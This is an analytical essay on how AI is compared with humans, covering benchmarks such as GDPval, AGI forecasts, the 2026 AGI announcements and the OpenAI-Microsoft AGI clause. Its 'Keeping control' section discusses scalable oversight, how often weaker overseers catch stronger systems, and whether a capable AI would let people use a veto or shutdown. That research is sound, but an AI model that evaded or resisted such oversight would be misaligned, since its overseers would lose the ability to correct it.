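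OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller test of the same kind. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer, meaning that at least 60 per cent of their tasks, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency, are digital. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

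Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a report, slide deck or spreadsheet. An expert needs about seven hours for an average task, and several weeks for the longest.

The main results come from 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. Experts from the occupation ranked the machine's work against a professional's, with neither labeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For each task, the researchers collected three attempts from each model and had three people grade each attempt.

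The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. This was close to parity with the professionals, but the gap is somewhat larger than it looks because ties count in the model's favour. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, a model as good as the professionals would win 40 per cent and tie 20 per cent, scoring 60 per cent.

The graders' judgements were not completely reliable either. Human graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. They may also have guessed which work came from a machine, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The scores also depended partly on how well the testers had set up the model. GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its work and page layouts carefully and improved the software around it.

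GDPval gives models all the information they need at the start and asks for a single finished product. It leaves out physical work, proprietary software and communication between people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when requests included less context, and many office requests leave context out. The headline score also counts the same number of tasks from each occupation, whatever the occupation's total pay, so a score of 50 per cent would not mean that a model could do half of the economically valuable work even in the 44 occupations covered.

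Later GDPval results are harder to compare with human performance. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead cites other tests of office and computer work, including AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which two models do the same task and a third judges the results. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how the firm turns wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In an early round, GPT-5.2 led with 1428, against 1185 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the higher-rated model should win about four times in five.

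By April 2026, GPT-5.5 led GDPval-AA with a rating of 1785, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). No human professionals take part, so the ratings compare models only with each other, not with people. The firm has since moved GDPval-AA out of its main index and relies on other tests of office work, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy. Their rival benchmark covers fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12 per cent. Choosing fields this way makes sense for following the most advanced models, but a test of "most economically valuable work" cannot leave out large parts of the economy just because AI companies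 are likely to earn less there.

### A measure with no humans in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not mention people at all. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and called their measure universal intelligence. An agent is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with new observations and rewards. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a maze or a stock market. The score is a sum:

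Universal intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. An agent scores well by collecting rewards in many environments, especially simple ones, since they have the most weight.

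One could in principle score a person in the same way, and "better than humans" would then mean having a higher score. But nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for finding K.

No program can find K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that searches the possible environments until it finds one with a K of more than a billion bits, and then runs it. This second program might be only a few million bits long, but it would produce an environment that, by the definition of K, no program shorter than a billion bits can produce, which is a contradiction. Researchers can show that K is no larger than some figure by finding a program of that length that produces the environment, but they cannot be sure in general that no shorter one exists.

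The measure also depends on the programming language, because an environment gets less weight the longer the program it requires, and that length varies between languages. A realistic law office would need such a long program that skill in contract law would add almost nothing to the score. Goldfeder and colleagues object, more basically, that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments.

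Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning the idea into a test would require solving practical problems. According to AGI Society, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a test that generates interactive environments automatically and adapts to agents of different speeds and abilities. Legg went on to help write both of Google DeepMind's human-based schemes.

### One system, several results

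Imagine a system tested on ten abilities. It scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on eight of them and at the 20th on the other two, say long-term planning and dealing with other people. For simplicity, suppose that each piece of paid work depends on just one of these abilities, and that work depending on the two weak ones earns 60 per cent of all pay.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
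| Mean percentile | (8 × 95 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10 | 80 |
| 90th percentile on most abilities | 8 of 10 reach it | Pass |
| 90th percentile on all abilities | 2 of 10 fall short | Fail |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | The strong abilities account for 40% of pay | Fail |

The mean of 80 is an average of ten separate percentile rankings, so it does not show that the system is better than 80 per cent of people overall. Far fewer than one person in five would reach the 80th percentile in all ten. Weighting the same percentiles by pay lowers the mean to 50. It is also unclear whether a single human scale makes sense.

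The system's DeepMind level would depend on the definition of "most". If a system had to reach the required percentile on 80 per cent of abilities, this one would be Expert. If it had to do so on 90 per cent, this one would be only Emerging, two levels lower, because two of its ten abilities are below the 50th percentile required for Competent. The economic result could also change without any improvement in the system. It would pass if wages shifted so that the two weak abilities accounted for 40 per cent of pay instead of 60.

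## Why do researchers and forecasters use the comparison?

Researchers have good reasons to compare machines with people, even though the result depends heavily on the scoring rule. How a machine's abilities compare with those of the people involved affects whether they could stop it if it were dangerous and whether an employer would replace them with it. The comparison also gives forecasters an event whose date they can predict.

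### Keeping control

Someone who checks a machine's work must understand it well enough to notice mistakes and act fast enough to correct them. Both become harder as the machine gets better and faster than the person. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes progress with oversight methods in limited settings but reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

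*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The researchers used four games: debate, a wargame, a search for hidden flaws in code, and Mafia, a party game about finding secret enemies. They gave each side an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in eleven. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only 9 to 14 per cent in the other games. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These results support comparing a machine with whoever supervises it, but debate differed so much from the other games that a single overall rating would be a poor guide.

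How easily a researcher can be supervised also matters, not just ability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers could widen the gap just by producing more code and experiments than people have time to review, even if each piece were easy to understand. But machines also leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which employees would not accept. A machine may therefore be easier to supervise than a person of the same ability.

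The safety argument does not depend on whether machines have experiences. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about calling machines "superhuman", but a machine with no inner life could still be hard to stop. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the same point about sentience in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

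Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a large company. With good staff and reports, a chief executive can make sensible decisions without following everything that goes on. But if everyone else in the company worked a hundred times faster, they would do nearly two years of work in one of the executive's weeks. Aguirre thinks superintelligence would be far worse than this, and compares a person in charge of it to a fern in charge of General Motors.

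He supports the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which is roughly the idea that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways to vary. He admits that the formal results have been checked less than ordinary mathematics. The law also seems to rule out too much, since chief executives run companies without that many possible responses. People often manage with much cruder control, such as the power to veto a plan or shut down a project. The harder problem is whether a more capable system would let them use that power.

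Aguirre accepts that AI at human or even expert level might be manageable, because the world is already full of clever people with their own aims, and they are more or less manageable. He doubts AI would stay at that level, since companies are competing to improve it and a sufficiently capable system could improve itself. In a later paper, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 435*, he argues that increasingly autonomous AI, unlike a tool, will absorb power from people rather than give it to them.

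Aguirre also proposes reading the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting independently, generality means breadth and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but takes no action is general and may be highly capable, but it has little autonomy. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

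The advantage of this definition is that a company can change each of the properties it lists. It can make a capable system safer by limiting its scope or requiring a person to approve its actions, and Aguirre would prefer that companies build tools of this kind. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. But a capable system with no autonomy could still help someone make a weapon, so the combination is a better guide to the risk of losing control than to the risk of misuse.

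Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon were among those who called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

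The statement and the institute's press release define superintelligence differently. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks would meet that definition but not the statement's, so a regulator would have to choose between them.

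### Predicting which work machines could do

An employer deciding between a machine and a worker has to compare their results and costs. Aguirre thinks companies want AGI in particular because it could replace workers one for one. A tool with little autonomy still needs someone to operate it, however good it is.

Even people who build AI have had difficulty making predictions about particular jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs received the most answers, 91, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners. Many respondents evidently expected work like their own to be among the last automated. By early 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was generating half of Google's new code.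 Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, so the respondents could still be right about the whole occupation.

AI research gets special attention because automating it could speed up everything else. Chan and colleagues divide the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI already does much of the coding, and in some cases it has been better than human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks. If AI systems can improve the software behind AI, the improved systems may be able to improve it further, and a company could run many copies of them day and night. A shortage of computing power could slow this down.

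Grace and colleagues asked about a strong version of this argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress speeds up more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Forecasters who want to know when such a process might start need to know when machines could do the work of human researchers.

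### Asking for a date

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would surpass humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The question about tasks received 1,714 answers, and the question about labour, which covered every occupation, received 774.

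The 69-year gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, put full automation of labour 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the tasks and occupations questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had considered specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and had tried to think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. When answering it, they may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when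 employers would adopt the machines.

The last explanation is plausible even though the question said "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake in their RAND report, which describes full automation of labour in this survey as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models mostly drafted that report, and people then checked it.

A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, and the other half for the number of years until that probability reached a fixed level. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50 per cent date was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. The published date of 2047 gives both methods equal weight.

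Newer forecasts use a more detailed standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

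| Forecast | Whom machines must beat | Work covered | Cost limit | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 researchers, tasks | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| 2023 researchers, occupations | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| 2026 experts | 90th-percentile professionals | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of people | 2050, if before 2100 |
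| 2026 superforecasters | Same as 2026 experts | Same as 2026 experts | Same as 2026 experts | 2047, if before 2100 |

The 2026 dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, half of 80 per cent, and would reach even odds some years later. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent. Their median date was 2047, the same year as in the earlier survey, but for a different event. A machine that cost three times as much as the workers it outperformed could count as AGI under the 2026 definition but not under the 2023 one.

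The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI existed. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2040 could still give a later date if they thought the panel would be slow to accept it. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss an earlier confusion of this kind, which led the institute to revise a report. A footnote to the 2026 results also defines AGI differently, with "top human performance" in place of the 90th percentile.

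Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. In an earlier analysis of the same panel's forecasts, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Would specific thresholds work better?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, has become almost useless. In the early 2000s, AI was so far from all of these ideas that the differences hardly mattered. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met most definitions at about the same time. But its abilities are very uneven, so current systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. By early 2026, serious people had announced AGI on several occasions, while others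 thought it was at least a decade away.

Toner objects to the term more than to the comparison. In her first Substack post, she preferred "human-level AI" because it sounds vaguer and so invites people to ask what it means. She now recommends naming the specific change that would matter. Fully automated AI research might lead to very rapid progress, and AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent mass unemployment. AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer depend on people. Conscious AI would raise moral questions about how to treat it. A single date for AGI would hide the possibility that these changes come decades apart.

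Automated AI research is probably the best candidate for a replacement threshold, because it is clearly connected to faster progress and companies have records of who does what. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revisit their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But "more than half" is as hard to measure as "most economically valuable work". As machines write more code, researchers may spend more time checking it, and the percentage then depends on whether checking counts as research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers use their time and the share of spending that goes to capital, because no single metric is reliable.

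*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead defines a milestone, the Automated Coder, by what a company would give up. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids percentiles and lists of tasks, but it still compares machines with people, and outsiders would have to guess what the company would choose.

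Narrower questions about the near future are easier to check than forecasts for 2050. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of software task AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about twice the best result when the survey opened. Within weeks, forecasters could see that progress was faster than they had expected.

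Even with a clear threshold, people may disagree about what happens next. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the institute because experts disagreed so much about the effects of automating AI research. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that reaching AGI would cause no sudden change, and that a company's announcement of it would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. This is persuasive for a law firm, which would still have to fit the machine into its work and win its clients' trust, but less so for AI research, where the company that builds the machine can use it immediately.

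A threshold for AI research would also do little to help the lawyers, since a system could be excellent at running experiments and poor at client meetings. They would still need a comparison with their own work. For oversight, a company could look back at how many of an AI system's errors got past human reviewers, which is a more direct measure than general ability. Chan and colleagues include such reviews among their metrics, although they expect them to take more effort than the other measures of oversight. The company could still count only the errors that someone eventually found.

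## Has AI already passed the human mark?

People had been announcing AGI for three years before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but they meant different things by the term. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had arrived with large language models. They based this on the range of things the models could do, including things nobody had directly trained them to do, rather than on how well the models did them.

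Language models, like chess programs, learn a single task, but Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting the next word of a text is a special one. He told Musser that a system cannot do it well without learning grammar and a great deal about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to do much else. People who lose the power of speech through brain damage may still play chess or compose music, but he argues that language and reasoning are harder to separate in language models.

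Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. People would not meet this demanding standard either.

### The case for equal treatment

In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already qualify as AGI. They used a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument, and several philosophers reply in the comments.

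Chen and his colleagues argue that machines' intelligence should be judged by the same standard as people's. People judge one another by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and often on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. The four see no sharp line between having general intelligence and lacking it, but they think clear cases can be recognised without one.

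They reject several further requirements for intelligence. They don't require initiative, which language models rarely show, because they would call an Oracle of Delphi intelligent even if it gave accurate answers only when consulted. They also don't disqualify models for needing many more examples than children do, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

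Their argument against requiring a body is less convincing. They say the requirement shows a bias towards humans, and point out that an alien who communicated only by radio could be intelligent. Daniel Story objects that their own definition of AGI refers to what humans can do. If some human cognitive tasks involve movement, the alien might well be intelligent and still fail that definition.

Tim Maudlin replies with an old counterexample. In principle, a big enough lookup table with a suitable response to every possible input could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin argues that good answers are better evidence of intelligence when they come from a person, because we know roughly what kind of thing produced them. An employer who only wants the work done may not care. But the objection also matters in practice, because someone who passes a bar exam can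 almost certainly count the chairs in the exam room, whereas a tester would have to check this separately for a machine.

### The announcements of 2026

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars within five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026), on the personal blog Find Way. In 2023 he had used a different test, under which software had to be reasonably competitive on tests of normal human intelligence. Very few people of normal intelligence have built a billion-dollar company, and a company can reach that value through one lucky product. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang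 says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) contrasted the March announcement with recent research papers that concluded the opposite.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he expected Astra, its predecessor or its successor to "cross most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had not happened that way.

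In the same interview, Brockman said he would look for a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, whether by changing the model itself or by writing notes. Journalists supplied other definitions, so readers could have understood his claim differently depending on which account they read. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the definition in OpenAI's charter. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that Brockman had meant systems generally smarter than humans.

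Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 were on the way. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, though they do not make Huang wrong. Investors were unmoved, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

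The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes this reply and treats Huang's claim as marketing. It also accuses Marcus of unfairly raising his standard for AGI, because he had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then judged Astra by a harder set of tasks.

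### Astra's results

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its most striking evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no written instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the puzzle's world behaves and plan a series of moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels.

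Astra has two overall scores on this benchmark, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, got the lower score with a standard harness that works with any company's model. It got the higher one with an adapter that preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who do not lose their train of thought after every move.

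Even so, ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, and warned that a perfect score would not prove that it was. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed, although he found the result impressive. He felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and Astra had written itself compact notes on the state of each puzzle and what each control did. He wanted to know how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

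The other scores in the AGI Society's comparison vary widely.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Office and computer work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks done by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult questions from many academic fields | 57.2% |
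| AutomationBench | Office and computer work | 41.4% |

None of these percentages is a human percentile. Astra's 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench would be poor if office workers usually scored 90, and excellent if they usually scored 30. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for some older proposals, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed.

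The comparison also includes the tasks that Forrester complained about. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten of them for a bet about AI at the end of 2027, and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. One task is to follow the plot of a new film. Another is to convert written proofs into a form a computer can check, which OpenAI says Astra did in September for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But three of the ten require Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. A system that failed all three could succeed at only seven tasks, so passing requires equaling the very best people in at least one of these fields. Almost every human would fail, and Forrester has a point that this standard is closer to superintelligence.

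### Famous proofs and easy questions

Goertzel told Musser in September that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Mathematical results from the next two months make that harder to say of AI in general. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate answers to difficult problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

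In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model, and a computer had checked every step. The community that maintains the checking software certified it the day after its release. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Human help seems to have mattered less in another case. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, with no human input. The algorithm refuted a widely held assumption about how long such problems must take.

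No living mathematician had managed any of this, so AI has clearly passed the human mark on these problems. Whether any single AI system has passed it in every field is a separate question. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. Computers can also check answers more easily in mathematics than in any other subject, so these successes are compatible with Marcus's prediction.

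*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Researchers at Google built them from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the errors, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

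Small error rates add up quickly. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would get the same question right five times in a row only about 86 per cent of the time. A twenty-clause contract with a 3 per cent chance of an error in each clause would be faultless barely more than half the time. People make slips too, so models should be compared with how consistently people answer, which is unlikely to be 100 per cent. The questions also came from known failures, so they probably make the models look weaker than an ordinary sample of easy questions would. Kelly and colleagues still have a good case that most benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. People base their expectations of a brilliant machine on the brilliant people they know, and a person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would rarely misread a simple picture.

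### Who decides?

No regulator certifies AGI, but for several years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on it. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this arrangement through the companies' public statements. OpenAI's charter provided the only public definition, and OpenAI would make the initial judgment on whether a system met it, according to Aguilera Briones. OpenAI could therefore weaken Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had achieved AGI.

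The companies later defined AGI by profit. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", although someone would still have to estimate what a system was *able* to earn. But profit is a very odd measure of intelligence, because one narrow but hugely profitable product could reach the threshold, while a general system with equally good and cheaper rivals might never earn enough.

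The expert panel was part of the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October, and several of those terms depended on its verdict. Until AGI, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and developers could get OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The companies would share revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. On exclusivity, at least, an early verdict would help OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. But Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted until 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end all of Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

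The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed, but in April they removed most of its practical importance. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms do not explain the change or specify whether the panel still has a role.

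Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era a little over four months later. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. By September, a declaration no longer had that effect, and no outside expert had to check it. Siegler takes this as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term.

### Judging a claim

Aguilera Briones proposes five criteria for deciding whether a definition of AGI is good enough to settle a public dispute. A definition scores high, partial or low on each. The scores are not totaled, because a total would hide where a definition is weak. The charter's definition scores partial on all five. The table gives the reason for each score and what each weakness means for the claim that Astra meets the definition.

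| Criterion | Weakness in the charter's definition | Consequence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Could competent people agree on the result of a test? | It leaves open which jobs count, and whether machines must be doing the work already or only be able to | The scores above do not cover most paid work |
| Is the required range of abilities fixed in advance? | Someone can choose the occupations when making the claim | A supporter could choose computer work and leave out nursing |
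| Is the role of autonomy clear? | "Highly autonomous" has no condition that a tester could check | Astra can carry out long tasks, but people may disagree about how much supervision is allowed |
| Is the standard of comparison specific? | It sets no level of skill, quality or cost for the human workers | Astra might beat a typical worker and lose to a good one |
| Does the rule keep the same meaning over time? | No dated list of jobs exists | The work that counts can change as machines take it over |

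Whether Astra is AGI under the charter is therefore undecided, and a better score on FrontierMath would not help decide it. A dated list of occupations, an agreed human baseline and a limit on supervision would make the claim testable, and it could turn out to be true.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and controls any changes to it. It could benefit from announcing AGI when raising money and from denying it when regulators are watching. The charter names no certifier and offers no appeal. Aguilera Briones does not treat a stake in a claim as proof that the claim is false, and admits a professional interest in the framework's adoption.

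The audit is meant especially for governments that have to use definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones cites an index of 19 Latin American countries that produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's economic output but receive only 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI. These countries have little influence over the tests that the leading companies adopt. Their governments may not be able to afford their own benchmarks, but they could employ people to examine an imported one and refuse changes that do not suit the country.

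These criteria suit disputes that need a yes-or-no answer. A rule for triggering safety measures should allow more false alarms, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges, because waiting for certainty could be dangerous. OpenAI had such a rule for Astra. Fried reports that the company slowed the model's release to add safety tests after finding that it might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI didn't have to settle whether Astra was AGI before applying the rule, but its own leaders still had the final say on whether the model had reached the critical level.

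## Is "human level" a coherent standard?

People who argue about whether Astra has reached human level assume that such a level exists. Some critics doubt it because people differ so much. Others point out that human intelligence is specialised, or that abilities can't be ranked on a single scale.

### Which human?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" has no definite meaning because people differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and the tools they can use. Setting a single level would require choosing which people, tasks and conditions to consider, as every definition of AGI does, and there is no agreement on those choices. Majumdar concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

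People vary even on questions that are meant to be easy. When Kelly and colleagues were building *Humanity's First Exam*, they gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, who could use pen and paper but no calculator or web search. The questions needed no specialist knowledge and typically took a minute or two, yet only 80.3 per cent of the answers were right. One question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three people had solved, along with others that were flawed. On the 136 questions that remained, 90.8 per cent of those same answers were right. A machine that scored 85 per cent on both lists would have been above human level on the long one and below it on the short one.

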